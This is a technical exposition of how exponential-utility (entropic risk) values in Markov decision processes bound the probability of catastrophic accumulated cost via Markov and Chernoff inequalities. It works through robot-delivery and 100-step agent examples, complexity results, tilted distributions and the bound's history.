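# Bounding the probability of catastrophic cost from an exponential-utility value

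## Accumulated cost, exponential utility and why tail probabilities are hard to compute

An exponential-utility value is the expected exponential of the total cost that a decision-making agent incurs. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists use it to measure risk because it gives large costs far more weight than an ordinary average does. Through Markov's inequality, it also sets an upper limit on the probability that the total cost reaches a catastrophic level. People who run a risky system usually want that probability itself, but the limit is useful because the probability is often hard to compute for an agent that acts over many steps, while the exponential-utility value is often easy.

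### Costs, policies and catastrophes

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a cost c(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that state s′ comes next. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) defines policies generally, so that the rule may use the whole history of states and actions. A policy that uses only the current state is called memoryless.

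We assume that every run of the process eventually reaches an end state, where costs stop. The accumulated cost C is the sum of all costs in the run, and it is random because the transitions are random. A run counts as a catastrophe if C is at least a fixed catastrophe level L. The probability of this, P(C ≥ L), is called the exceedance probability.

Take a robot that carries a blood sample from a clinic to a laboratory. Cost is time in hours, and the sample spoils if the trip lasts six hours or more, so L = 6. The first leg, from the clinic to a junction, takes 1 hour or 3 hours with equal probability. At the junction the robot chooses between a main road, which always takes 3 hours, and a mountain pass, which takes 1 hour if it is open and 6 if it is blocked, again with equal probability. (The numbers are those of an abstract three-state example by Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds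 of Staying on Budget*.)

If the robot always takes the main road, the trip lasts 4 or 6 hours, 5 on average, and the exceedance probability is 1/2. If it always takes the pass, the trip lasts 2, 4, 7 or 9 hours with equal chances, 5.5 on average, and the exceedance probability is also 1/2.

### The exponential moment and the entropic risk

Choose a positive number θ, the risk parameter. The exponential moment of the accumulated cost is

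M(θ) = E[exp(θC)],

and the entropic risk is the same value in units of cost:

ρ(θ) = (1/θ) log M(θ),

with the natural logarithm. A cost that is certain to equal k has entropic risk k, and adding a constant to C adds the same constant to ρ(θ). For a random cost, ρ(θ) is the certain cost that an agent with this utility would regard as equally bad.

Two limits show what θ does. When θ is small, the exponential expands to M(θ) = 1 + θE[C] + (θ²/2)E[C²] + …, and taking the logarithm and dividing by θ leaves

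ρ(θ) ≈ E[C] + (θ/2) Var(C).

So using a small θ amounts to penalizing the agent for variance as well as for average cost. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula is exact for a normally distributed cost.

When θ is large, the worst outcome takes over. If the largest possible cost is m and it occurs with probability p, then M(θ) lies between p·exp(θm) and exp(θm), and therefore

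m − (1/θ) log(1/p) ≤ ρ(θ) ≤ m.

As θ grows, ρ(θ) tends to m, however small p is. If the cost has no largest value, ρ(θ) either grows without limit or becomes infinite at some finite θ.

For the robot's two policies the values, in hours, come out as follows.

| θ | Main road: ρ(θ) | Main road: mean + (θ/2)·variance | Pass: ρ(θ) | Pass: mean + (θ/2)·variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.86 | 5.86 |
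| 0.5 | 5.24 | 5.25 | 7.01 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 7.75 | 9.13 |
| 5 | 5.86 | 7.50 | 8.72 | 23.63 |

At θ = 1 the approximation for the pass already exceeds 9 hours, the longest trip possible, so exponential utility can be read as "mean plus a bit of variance" only when θ is near zero. The entropic risk also distinguishes between two policies with the same exceedance probability, because it depends on whether a trip takes 6 hours or 9.

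### Origins, and a warning about signs

*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) applied the criterion to Markov decision processes, with one procedure for processes of finite duration and another for infinite duration. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit Howard and Matheson with the first work in the field and with its name. "Risk-sensitive" still often means simply that the exponential is used. *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) treated linear systems with random disturbances and an exponential of a quadratic cost. The optimal controller was still linear, but it depended on the covariance of the noise, unlike the controller that minimises expected quadratic cost. The survey of earlier work in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021)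 lists later applications to missile guidance, inventory control and satellite attitude control.

The sign of the risk parameter varies across the literature, depending on whether a paper maximises rewards or minimises costs. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, use costs and a positive parameter, which is the convention here. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, use rewards and allow any base b > 1 in place of e. In Smith and Chapman's paper, θ is negative, and the table writes it as θ′.

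| Source | Entropic risk as written there | Risk-averse range | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bäuerle and Rieder | (1/γ) log E[exp(γY)], Y a cost | γ > 0 | C = Y, θ = γ |
| Baier and colleagues | −(1/γ) log_b E[b^(−γX)], X a reward | γ > 0 | C = −X, θ = γ log b, sign of the risk reversed |
| Marthe and colleagues | (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], R a reward | β < 0 | C = −R, θ = −β, sign of the risk reversed; "R ≤ T" becomes "C ≥ L" with L = −T |
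| Smith and Chapman | (−2/θ′) log E[exp(−θ′Z/2)], Z a cost | θ′ < 0 | C = Z, θ = −θ′/2 |

Baier and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, so the corresponding cost C is never positive and its exponential moment always lies between 0 and 1. If costs are instead non-negative, the exponential moment is at least 1 and can be infinite. A theorem about non-negative rewards over an unlimited horizon therefore does not necessarily hold for non-negative costs.

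### The backward recursion

Fix a memoryless policy, and let a be the action it takes in state s. Write V(s) for the expected exponential of θ times the cost still to come when the agent stands in s. That cost is c(s,a) plus a remainder R, and

exp(θ(c(s,a) + R)) = exp(θc(s,a)) · exp(θR).

The agent's state and action determine the first factor. The second has expected value V(s′) once the next state s′ is known. Averaging over s′ gives

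V(s) = exp(θc(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states and V equals 1 at the end state. For a process of finite length, a computer starts at the end and works backwards, and the value at the starting state is M(θ). If the cost also depends on the next state, as the robot's travel times do, the exponential factor moves inside the sum.

With θ = 0.5 and the main road, the value at the junction is exp(1.5) = 4.48. At the clinic, the value is 4.48 times the average of exp(0.5) and exp(1.5), or 13.74. Twice the logarithm of 13.74 is 5.24, the figure in the table of robot values.

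To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, take the smallest value over the available actions at each state:

V*(s) = min over a of exp(θc(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

When the number of steps is limited, V* also depends on how many remain. At the junction, the main road scores 4.48 and the pass scores 10.87, so the robot takes the main road.

The calculation does not depend on the time the robot has already spent. If the robot reaches the junction after y hours, the expected exponential of the whole trip is exp(θy) times the value at the junction. This factor multiplies the score of every action alike, so it cannot change which score is smallest, and the robot takes the main road whether the first leg took 1 hour or 3. Bäuerle and Rieder prove this as a special case of a more general theorem. For an arbitrary continuous and increasing utility function, the recursion has to run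 over pairs of state and accumulated cost, but for the exponential it needs only the state.

This keeps the amount of computation small. According to Marthe and colleagues, finding an optimal policy takes on the order of S²·A·H operations for S states, A actions and H steps, regardless of the size of the costs. They also cite earlier proofs that no other non-linear risk measure has a recursion of this kind on the original states. Conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst runs, a chosen fraction of all runs, is a popular alternative, but Smith and Chapman had to add a state variable for the cost accumulated so far to optimise it exactly.

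Exponentials of rational numbers are generally irrational, which complicates exact comparisons. Baier and colleagues had to assume Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, to show that comparing the optimal entropic risk with a threshold is decidable when the base is e. Approximating the optimal risk is much easier and, for their decision processes, takes time polynomial in the size of the model, the number of digits of precision and the magnitude of the rewards. An approximation is enough for an upper bound on a probability, provided it is rounded up.

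### Why the exceedance probability resists

The exceedance probability is also an expectation, of a step function that equals 1 when C ≥ L and 0 otherwise. But a step function of a sum does not split into a product, so the best choice can depend on the cost accumulated so far, as in the robot example. If the first leg takes 1 hour, the main road delivers the sample at 4 hours, in time. If the first leg takes 3 hours, the main road delivers it at exactly 6 hours, which is too late, while the pass gives an even chance of arriving at 4. The best policy therefore takes the main road after a fast leg and the pass after a slow one, and its exceedance probability is 1/4. Every memoryless policy has an exceedance probability of 1/2, including one that tosses a coin at the junction. Minimising the average time would not find the best policy either, because that policy averages 5.25 hours, while always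 taking the main road averages 5.

So the agent has to track its running total, and so does any program that computes the probability this way. The number of totals to distinguish grows with L, and therefore exponentially in the number of digits needed to write L. Baier and colleagues note in their review of earlier results that optimal policies for this kind of objective can require exponential memory.

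Haase and Kiefer give strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the bookkeeping for processes with whole-number costs written in binary. Their results depend on whether the agent still has choices to make.

A fixed memoryless policy leaves no decisions to make, so the process reduces to a Markov chain. Consider a chain of n stages in which stage i adds a cost kᵢ with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The exponential moment is a product of n factors, each equal to (1 + exp(θkᵢ))/2. The probability that the total cost reaches L is the number of subsets of k₁, …, kₙ whose sum is at least L, divided by 2ⁿ, and with 60 stages there are more than 10¹⁸ subsets. Haase and Kiefer's hardness proof for chains without cycles starts from a counting problem of this kind. For such chains, deciding whether the probability of staying within a budget reaches a given threshold is PP-complete,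 so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For chains with cycles, they show that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They also show that it is hard for PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit outputs a positive number, though that proof uses a combination of several cost limits rather than one.

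When the agent can choose its actions, the question becomes whether some policy keeps the probability of staying within budget above the threshold. Without cycles, this is PSPACE-complete even for a single budget. An agent with a budget would normally prefer to spend less, so Haase and Kiefer's proof gives every expense a small chance, proportional to its amount, of ending the run at once. An agent that reaches the last stage is certain to overspend, so it does best by spending as close to the full budget as possible without exceeding it, which requires solving a hard arithmetic puzzle against random moves. For decision processes with cycles, the general problem is EXP-complete, and so provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, but this result again relies on cost conditions more complicated than a single limit. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem with a single limit is as hard.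 The established result for the probability of exceeding one catastrophe level is therefore PSPACE-hardness. This also holds for the question of whether every policy stays within budget often enough, which is what a certifier would ask about an agent whose policy is unknown.

These are worst-case results, and they depend on the size of the numbers. If costs are small integers and L is a few hundred, tracking the running total is feasible. It becomes hard when costs are large or finely graded, because few runs then share the same total. For a fixed policy, one can also simulate and count how many runs end in catastrophe. But an event with a probability of one in a million occurs only about once in a million runs. Simulation also helps little in choosing among policies, because it is generally unclear which ones to simulate, as Smith and Chapman remark about conditional value-at-risk.

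## From the exponential-utility value to a bound on the probability

Markov's inequality turns M(θ), which one backward pass computes, into a number that the exceedance probability cannot exceed.

### Markov's inequality and the conversion

Let X be a random quantity that is never negative, and let a be a positive number. Markov's inequality is

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

The proof uses a second quantity Y, which equals a in every run where X ≥ a and 0 in every other run. Y never exceeds X, so E[Y] is at most E[X]. Since E[Y] = a·P(X ≥ a), dividing by a gives the inequality. For example, if the average income in a town is 30,000 and nobody's income is negative, at most a tenth of the people can earn 300,000 or more.

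Now take X = exp(θC) and a = exp(θL). Since θ is positive, exp(θC) rises with C, so the cost reaches L in exactly those runs where exp(θC) reaches exp(θL). The exponential is also never negative, even if some costs are. Therefore

P(C ≥ L) = P(exp(θC) ≥ exp(θL)) ≤ M(θ)exp(−θL).

Because M(θ) equals exp(θρ(θ)), the right-hand side can also take the form

P(C ≥ L) ≤ exp(−θ(L − ρ(θ))).

This is the exponential bound at θ. The second form depends only on θ and the margin L − ρ(θ), which is the catastrophe level minus the entropic risk. Each additional 1/θ of margin divides the bound by e, about 2.72. The bound is informative only when the margin is positive, because otherwise it is at least 1, and every probability is at most 1.

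The robot example from the previous section shows both cases. At θ = 1 and a catastrophe level of 6 hours, the main road has an entropic risk of 5.43 hours, which gives a bound of 0.57. The mountain pass has an entropic risk of 7.75 hours, which gives a bound of 5.74, uninformative because it exceeds 1. The true probability is 0.5 on both routes.

Because of the margin, the method also cannot give a useful bound for a catastrophe level at or below the expected cost, whatever the choice of θ. *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) notes that entropic risk only rises from the expected cost as θ grows.

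### The 100-step agent

The robot's catastrophes are too common to show how the bound is useful. A better example is an agent that takes 100 steps, each of which independently costs 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A run is a catastrophe if its total cost reaches L = 10. The total cost is a binomial random variable, which *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) defines as a sum of independent variables that each equal 1 with the same probability and 0 otherwise.

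Each step multiplies the exponential moment by 0.99 + 0.01·exp(θ), so

M(θ) = (0.99 + 0.01·exp(θ))¹⁰⁰.

M(1) is about 5.49. The entropic risk at θ = 1 is therefore log 5.49 = 1.70, and the margin below the catastrophe level of 10 is 8.30. The exponential bound is exp(−8.30), or about 0.00025, so the probability of catastrophe is at most about 1 in 4,000 per run. If the catastrophe level were 12, the same M(1) would give a bound of 0.000034.

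Markov's inequality applied to the cost itself does much worse. The agent's average cost is 1, so the bound is 1/10. Cantelli's inequality, which also uses the variance, states that for any t > 0

P(C ≥ E[C] + t) ≤ Var(C)/(Var(C) + t²).

Cantelli's inequality also follows from Markov's inequality. If C is at least E[C] + t, then (C − E[C] + u)² is at least (t + u)² for any u ≥ 0. By Markov's inequality, the probability that C is at least E[C] + t is therefore at most (Var(C) + u²)/(t + u)², which is smallest when u = Var(C)/t. For the 100-step agent, the variance is 0.99 and t is 9, so the bound is about 0.012, almost fifty times the exponential bound.

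The exponential gives a better bound here because it weights catastrophic runs far more heavily than ordinary ones. A run that costs 10 counts as 22,026 in the average that defines M(1), while a run that costs 1 counts as 2.72. The average is only 5.49, so runs that cost 10 must be rare.

### What the proof assumes

The derivation has three premises, the first of which is that θ is positive. If θ were negative, exp(θC) would fall as C rises, and the same steps would bound the probability that the cost is at most L.

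Second, M(θ) must be finite. Suppose an agent repeats a task until it succeeds, each attempt adds 1 to its cost, and each attempt has an even chance of success. It needs exactly k attempts with probability 1/2ᵏ, so M(θ) is the sum of (exp(θ)/2)ᵏ over all positive integers k. That sum is finite only when θ is below log 2, about 0.69. At θ = 1 the exponential moment is infinite and the bound gives no information, although the agent needs ten or more attempts in only one run out of 512. This agent's breakdown point, the value of θ at or above which the exponential moment is infinite, is log 2.

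Third, the expectation must use the true probabilities. If each step of the 100-step agent really cost 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, about 55 per cent of runs would reach the catastrophe level, and the bound of 0.00025 would be wrong.

The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent. Accounts of it often assume independence because many of them concern sums of independent variables, such as coin flips. The proof in *Herman Chernoff (1923-2026)* (2026), an obituary of the bound's namesake on the blog Computational Complexity, first applies Markov's inequality, which does not require independence. It uses independence only afterwards, to split the exponential moment of the sum into a product of one factor per term.

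A variant of the 100-step agent, with its steps divided into ten blocks of ten, shows why the distinction matters. In 90 per cent of runs, every step costs 0. In the other 10 per cent, one randomly chosen block fails, and every step in it costs 1. Each step still costs 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the total cost is now either 0 or 10, and one run in ten is a catastrophe.

Multiplying the factors for the separate steps would again give 5.49 and a bound of 0.00025, which is 400 times too small. The true exponential moment at θ = 1 is 0.9 + 0.1·exp(10), or about 2,204, which gives a bound of 0.10004. So the inequality holds for dependent steps as long as M(θ) takes the dependence into account.

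In a Markov decision process, the costs of successive steps are usually dependent, because an accident at one step can leave the agent in a worse state for the next. The backward recursion accounts for this dependence, so Marthe and colleagues apply the bound to the total reward without assuming that the steps are independent.

### Working back from a target probability

A certifier often starts from the other end, with a tolerable probability δ, and asks what the exponential-utility value must be. The exponential bound is at most δ exactly when

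ρ(θ) ≤ L − log(1/δ)/θ.

The entropic risk must therefore be at least log(1/δ)/θ below the catastrophe level. Each tenfold cut in δ adds 2.30/θ to the required margin.

For the 100-step agent at θ = 1, a target of one in a thousand requires an entropic risk of at most 10 − 6.91 = 3.09. The agent's entropic risk is 1.70, so it passes. It fails for a target of one in ten thousand, which requires an entropic risk of at most 0.79. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the agent's catastrophe probability may still be at most one in ten thousand.

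Some targets are impossible for any agent with non-negative costs to meet. At θ = 1 and L = 10, a δ below exp(−10), or about 0.000045, would require a negative entropic risk, so even an agent that never incurs any cost would fail to meet it.

The same condition also gives the lowest catastrophe level that the bound can certify for a fixed δ, which is ρ(θ) + log(1/δ)/θ. With δ equal to one in ten thousand, this is 1.70 + 9.21 = 10.91 for the 100-step agent. Its costs are whole numbers, so the lowest certified level is 11. Minimising ρ(θ) + log(1/δ)/θ over θ gives the entropic value-at-risk, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in papers of 2011 and 2012, according to *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017).

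### A sharper bound for non-negative costs

The harmless agent fails because its exponential moment is 1, not 0. When costs are non-negative, exp(θC) is never below 1, and the derivation so far makes no use of that fact. Subtracting 1 leaves a quantity that is still non-negative, so Markov's inequality applies to exp(θC) − 1 with the threshold exp(θL) − 1. For L > 0 this gives the shifted bound:

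P(C ≥ L) ≤ (M(θ) − 1)/(exp(θL) − 1).

With M = M(θ) and K = exp(θL), multiplying out the inequality shows that the shifted bound (M − 1)/(K − 1) is no larger than the exponential bound M/K exactly when M ≤ K. When M > K, both bounds exceed 1 and are useless.

For the 100-step agent, the shifted bound at θ = 1 is 4.49/22,025, or about 0.00020, which is 18 per cent lower than the exponential bound. The reduction is much greater for very safe agents. If each step cost 1 with probability 0.0001, M(1) would be 1.017. The exponential bound would then be 0.000046, barely above its floor of exp(−10), while the shifted bound would be about 0.0000008. For an agent that never incurs a cost, the shifted bound is zero.

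As θ falls to 0, the exponential bound tends to 1, while the shifted bound tends to E[C]/L, because its numerator is approximately θE[C] and its denominator approximately θL. This limit is the bound that Markov's inequality gives when applied to the cost itself.

The shifted bound is also the tightest bound obtainable from M(θ) at a single θ. Suppose the cost is L with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then M(θ) = 1 − p + p·exp(θL), and solving for p gives (M(θ) − 1)/(exp(θL) − 1), which is the shifted bound. Such a cost exists for every value of M(θ) between 1 and exp(θL), so no smaller bound can hold for all non-negative costs with that value.

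The agent with block failures has exactly this distribution. The table compares it with the original agent, using θ = 1 for the last two rows.

| Bound on P(C ≥ 10) | What it uses | Independent steps | Block failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, on the cost itself | mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cantelli | mean and variance | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| Exponential | M(1) | 0.00025 | 0.10004 |
| Shifted | M(1), costs non-negative | 0.00020 | 0.1 |

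A smaller bound requires more information than M(1), such as the average cost. For the original agent, the 0-or-10 cost that attains the shifted bound averages only 0.002, whereas the agent's own cost averages 1, so knowing the average rules that cost out. Nearly all runs cost less than 10, and those runs must still average almost 1. By the convexity of the exponential, they therefore contribute at least about 2.71 to M(1), which is 5.49. The remainder limits the probability of catastrophe to at most 0.00013.

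Knowing the smallest possible cost helps in the same way. The robot's trip by the main road never takes less than 4 hours, so the shifted bound applies to the excess over 4 hours, with a catastrophe level of 2 hours. The excess is either 0 or 2 hours, so the bound equals the true probability, 0.5.

### What a large value does not show

These inequalities give only upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe, so a small M(θ) proves that catastrophe is unlikely, but a large M(θ) is no evidence that it is likely.

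One reason is that an extremely rare outcome can dominate the average. Suppose an agent's cost is zero except for a one-in-a-million chance of 50. At θ = 1, its exponential moment is about 5 × 10¹⁵ and its entropic risk is about 36, far above a catastrophe level of 10, yet the probability of exceeding that level is still one in a million. Designers often want this sensitivity. *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information* (2026) uses the entropic risk to summarise simulated runs because it penalises policies with rare but severe failures. The entropic risk works well as a penalty, but it does not measure how often those failures occur.

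Runs that are not catastrophes can also make the value large. An agent whose cost is always exactly 9 never reaches 10, but its exponential moment at θ = 1 is 8,103. The agent with block failures has a moment of only 2,204, even though it reaches 10 in a tenth of its runs. Even for the original 100-step agent, runs with a cost of 5 or less account for about 95 per cent of M(1).

A large value does support one conclusion. If ρ(θ) is greater than L, some runs must cost more than L, since otherwise exp(θC) could not average more than exp(θL). Catastrophe is then possible, though perhaps very rare. To say how likely it is at least, one also needs the largest possible cost m. Runs below L contribute less than exp(θL) and the others at most exp(θm), so

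P(C ≥ L) ≥ (M(θ) − exp(θL))/(exp(θm) − exp(θL)).

For the robot's mountain pass, with m = 9 and θ = 1, this gives a lower bound of 0.25, while the true probability is 0.5. If costs have no known maximum, M(θ) gives no such lower bound.

### Who found the bound

According to Seneta's encyclopedia entry *Bernstein, Sergei Natanovich*, the inequality for a fixed θ is the most common of several results known as Bernstein's inequality, a name that goes back to a 1924 paper. "Chernoff bound" usually refers to the smallest exponential bound over all θ.

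Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, had already found the exponential rate that this minimisation produces. He worked on insurance, where a company needs the probability that many independent claims add up to an unusually large sum. The normal approximation can be badly wrong that far from the average. Cramér assumed that the exponential moment of a single claim is finite for θ near zero, and showed that the probability that n claims total more than a fixed multiple of n behaves like a constant times exp(−αn)/√n, where α is the rate given by the best θ.

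Cramér's theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, whereas the exponential bound holds for a run of any length. The 1938 version also required the distribution of a single claim to have a part with a density, which excludes costs that can only be 0 or 1, like those of the 100-step agent. Later versions dropped that condition.

Chernoff's *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952) compares statistical tests by the sample sizes they need for similar error probabilities. It uses the fact that the tail probability of a sum of n independent observations behaves roughly like the nth power of a minimised exponential moment. Chernoff explained in Bather's *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (1996) that he did not know Cramér's work at the time. His own derivation was laborious, and his colleague Herman Rubin showed him the short argument from an inequality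 of Markov's type. Chernoff said that the bound "is certainly Rubin's". He had acknowledged Rubin's help in a technical report but left the acknowledgement out of the published paper because the argument seemed so trivial, and he later regretted this.

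## How the bound changes with the risk parameter

Every positive θ gives a valid exponential bound, but some are hundreds of times smaller than others. The table shows several bounds for the 100-step agent from the previous section. Each of its steps costs 1 with probability 0.01, and its catastrophe level is 10. The last column shows why the bound is smallest where it is.

| θ | Entropic risk ρ(θ) | Exponential bound | Mean cost under the tilted distribution |
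|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 |
| log 11 ≈ 2.40 | 3.97 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| 3 | 5.82 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.9 |
| 4 | 10.73 | 18 | 35.5 |

The bound's exponent multiplies the margin L − ρ(θ) by θ, but raising θ also raises the entropic risk ρ(θ), which reduces the margin. At θ = 0.1 the margin is almost 9, but the bound is still 0.41 because θ is so small. At this θ, a run that costs 10 counts only 2.7 times as much in the exponential average as a run that costs nothing, so a low average does little to rule out such runs.

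At θ = 4 the margin is negative, because runs far worse than the catastrophe level dominate the average. The probability that a run costs exactly 35 is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but such runs contribute 8 per cent of M(4). The bound is useless for θ above about 3.88, because it exceeds 1 there.

### Finding the best θ

The logarithm of the exponential bound is

g(θ) = log M(θ) − θL.

The derivative of M(θ) is E[C exp(θC)], so

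g′(θ) = E[C exp(θC)]/M(θ) − L.

The fraction is an average of the cost in which each run carries a weight proportional to exp(θC). These weights define the tilted distribution, which gives each run the probability

P_θ(run) = P(run) exp(θC)/M(θ).

The derivatives of g are g′(θ) = E_θ[C] − L and g″(θ) = Var_θ(C), where E_θ and Var_θ are the mean and variance under this distribution. A variance is never negative, so g is convex, and a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

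At θ = 0 the function g is zero and its slope is E[C] − L. If the catastrophe level lies above the average cost, g therefore starts by falling, and it goes on falling until

E_θ[C] = L.

At the best θ, the mean cost under the tilted distribution equals the catastrophe level. For the 100-step agent, tilting changes the probability that a step costs 1 from 0.01 to 0.01·exp(θ)/(0.99 + 0.01·exp(θ)). For the mean cost to be 10, this probability must be 0.1, so exp(θ) = 11.

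For a general Markov decision process with a fixed policy, a computer can find the best θ by bisection. The backward recursion already yields V(s), the expected exponential of θ times the remaining cost. Differentiating it with respect to θ gives a second recursion,

V′(s) = c(s,a)V(s) + exp(θc(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) V′(s′),

with V′ = 0 at the end state. The tilted mean is V′ divided by V at the starting state. If it is below L, the best θ is higher, and if it is above L, the best θ is lower. Starting from the interval between 2 and 3, the 100-step agent has a tilted mean of 10.96 at θ = 2.5, so the search moves down. At 2.25 the mean is 8.75, so the search moves up. There is no need to be exact: θ = 2.5 already gives a bound of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, five per cent above the smallest.

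When L is the largest possible cost, no finite θ gives the best bound. For example, when the robot of the first section takes the main road, its trip lasts 4 or 6 hours with equal probability, and the sample spoils at 6. The exponential bound is (1 + exp(−2θ))/2, which falls towards the true probability of 0.5 as θ grows but never reaches it. On the mountain pass, the average trip of 5.5 hours is so close to the catastrophe level that even the best θ, about 0.07, gives a bound of 0.98.

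A certifier who starts from a target probability δ minimises ρ(θ) + log(1/δ)/θ over θ instead. This expression is convex in 1/θ, so here too any local minimum is a global minimum.

### How a catastrophe would most plausibly arise

The tilted distribution also describes an agent. Under a fixed policy, its runs are those of a Markov chain with transition probabilities

P_θ(s′|s) = exp(θc(s,a)) P(s′|s,a) V(s′)/V(s).

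The backward recursion ensures that the new chain's transition probabilities sum to 1. The new chain moves more often than the original into states that lead to high costs. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022), Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues use the same construction for chains that never end and call it the twisted kernel.

At the best θ, each step of the tilted 100-step agent has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1. Its catastrophes therefore most plausibly come from steps failing ten times as often as usual throughout the run. For the agent with block failures, whose steps have the same individual probabilities, raising θ concentrates the tilted distribution on runs in which one whole block fails. An engineer would guard against these two kinds of failure differently.

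Relative entropy makes "most plausibly" precise. For a distribution Q over runs, D(Q‖P) is the average under Q of log(Q/P), and it measures how far Q departs from the true distribution P. For every Q and θ,

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_θ) + θE_Q[C] − log M(θ).

Because relative entropy is never negative, any Q whose average cost is at least L has a relative entropy of at least θL − log M(θ) with respect to P. At the best θ, the tilted distribution attains this minimum, so it is the smallest change to the agent's behaviour, measured by relative entropy, that raises the average cost to the catastrophe level L. The Chernoff bound is the exponential of minus this relative entropy. For the 100-step agent, each step contributes 0.1·log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.99) = 0.1445, so the total is 14.45 and the bound is exp(−14.45) = 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, as in the table.

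The picture can be misleading when costs come in one large lump. For the agent that has a one-in-a-million chance of costing 50 and otherwise costs nothing, the best θ at L = 10 is about 0.25. At that θ, four in five tilted runs cost nothing and the rest cost 50, so the average is 10 even though no run costs close to 10. The bound is 0.10, a hundred thousand times the true probability, whereas the shifted bound tends to 0.000005 as θ falls to 0.

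Moulos and Anantharam (2019), in *Optimal Chernoff and Hoeffding Bounds for Finite State Markov Chains*, credit Esscher (1932) with tilting and Miller (1961) with extending it to transition matrices. They consider long runs with a fixed number of steps n, where the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P(s′|s)exp(θc(s′)) replaces M(θ). The logarithm of this eigenvalue is convex in θ, and its derivative is the long-run average cost of the tilted chain, so the best θ satisfies the same condition as before, now per step. The bound on the probability of a high average cost is a constant times the nth power of the minimised one-step factor. The constant depends on the chain and its costs but not on n or the threshold, and it equals 1 when the steps are independent. The theorem requires some conditions on which transitions are possible, and these hold whenever all transitions have positive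 probability.

### Taste for risk and the choice of θ

In exponential utility, θ expresses how strongly a decision-maker dislikes risk. The θ that gives the best bound is generally different, because it changes with the catastrophe level L even when the decision-maker's attitude to risk stays the same. For the 100-step agent, the best θ is 1.65 when L = 5, 2.40 when L = 10 and 3.21 when L = 20. It also depends on the unit of cost, so measuring cost in minutes instead of hours divides θ by 60.

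θ is also hard to choose as a measure of risk preference. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) write in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that it is difficult to interpret and has no clear relation to more familiar risk measures. Marthe and colleagues agree, and instead choose the θ that gives the tightest bound. This is easy for a fixed policy. An engineer who designed the 100-step agent with θ = 1 can keep its policy and evaluate it at θ = 2.40, which cuts the bound by a factor of 470.

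Reporting the smallest bound from many values of θ requires no correction for the number of values tried if M(θ) is exact. Each bound is then a correct upper limit on the same probability, so the smallest is correct too. Repeated statistical tests do need a correction, because each test has its own chance of a false alarm and these chances add up. The bounds can also be wrong when M(θ) is estimated from simulated runs, and choosing the smallest tends to select values of θ at which the estimate is too low.

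### Runs of unbounded length

The 100-step agent's total cost can never exceed 100, so M(θ) is finite for every θ. If a run has no length limit, there may be a breakdown point beyond which M(θ) is infinite, as there is for the agent that repeats a task until it succeeds.

Fix a memoryless policy and leave out the end state. Let B be the matrix with entries exp(θc(s))P(s′|s) for the remaining states, where c(s) is the cost of the action that the policy takes in s, and let b be the vector with entries exp(θc(s))P(end|s). Runs that end at the first step contribute b to the vector of exponential moments, runs that end at the second contribute Bb, and so on, so that

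V = b + Bb + B²b + …

This series converges if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Su and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can have a finite value only if the spectral radius is below 1. Their matrix has a minus sign in the exponent because they use rewards instead of costs. They assume that the process may start in any state, but in general only the states that the agent can reach matter.

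At θ = 0 the matrix contains ordinary probabilities, and its spectral radius is below 1 because every run ends. The entries for costly states grow with θ, and the breakdown point is the θ at which the spectral radius reaches 1. A costly loop causes the breakdown. Each extra trip round the loop multiplies a run's weight by the exponential of θ times the loop's cost, and its probability by the chance of going round again. Once the increase in weight offsets the decrease in probability, longer runs contribute as much as shorter ones, and their sum is infinite.

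Take an agent that ends its run with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise pays 1 and carries on. The probability that its cost reaches k is 0.9ᵏ, the average cost is 9, and

M(θ) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9·exp(θ)).

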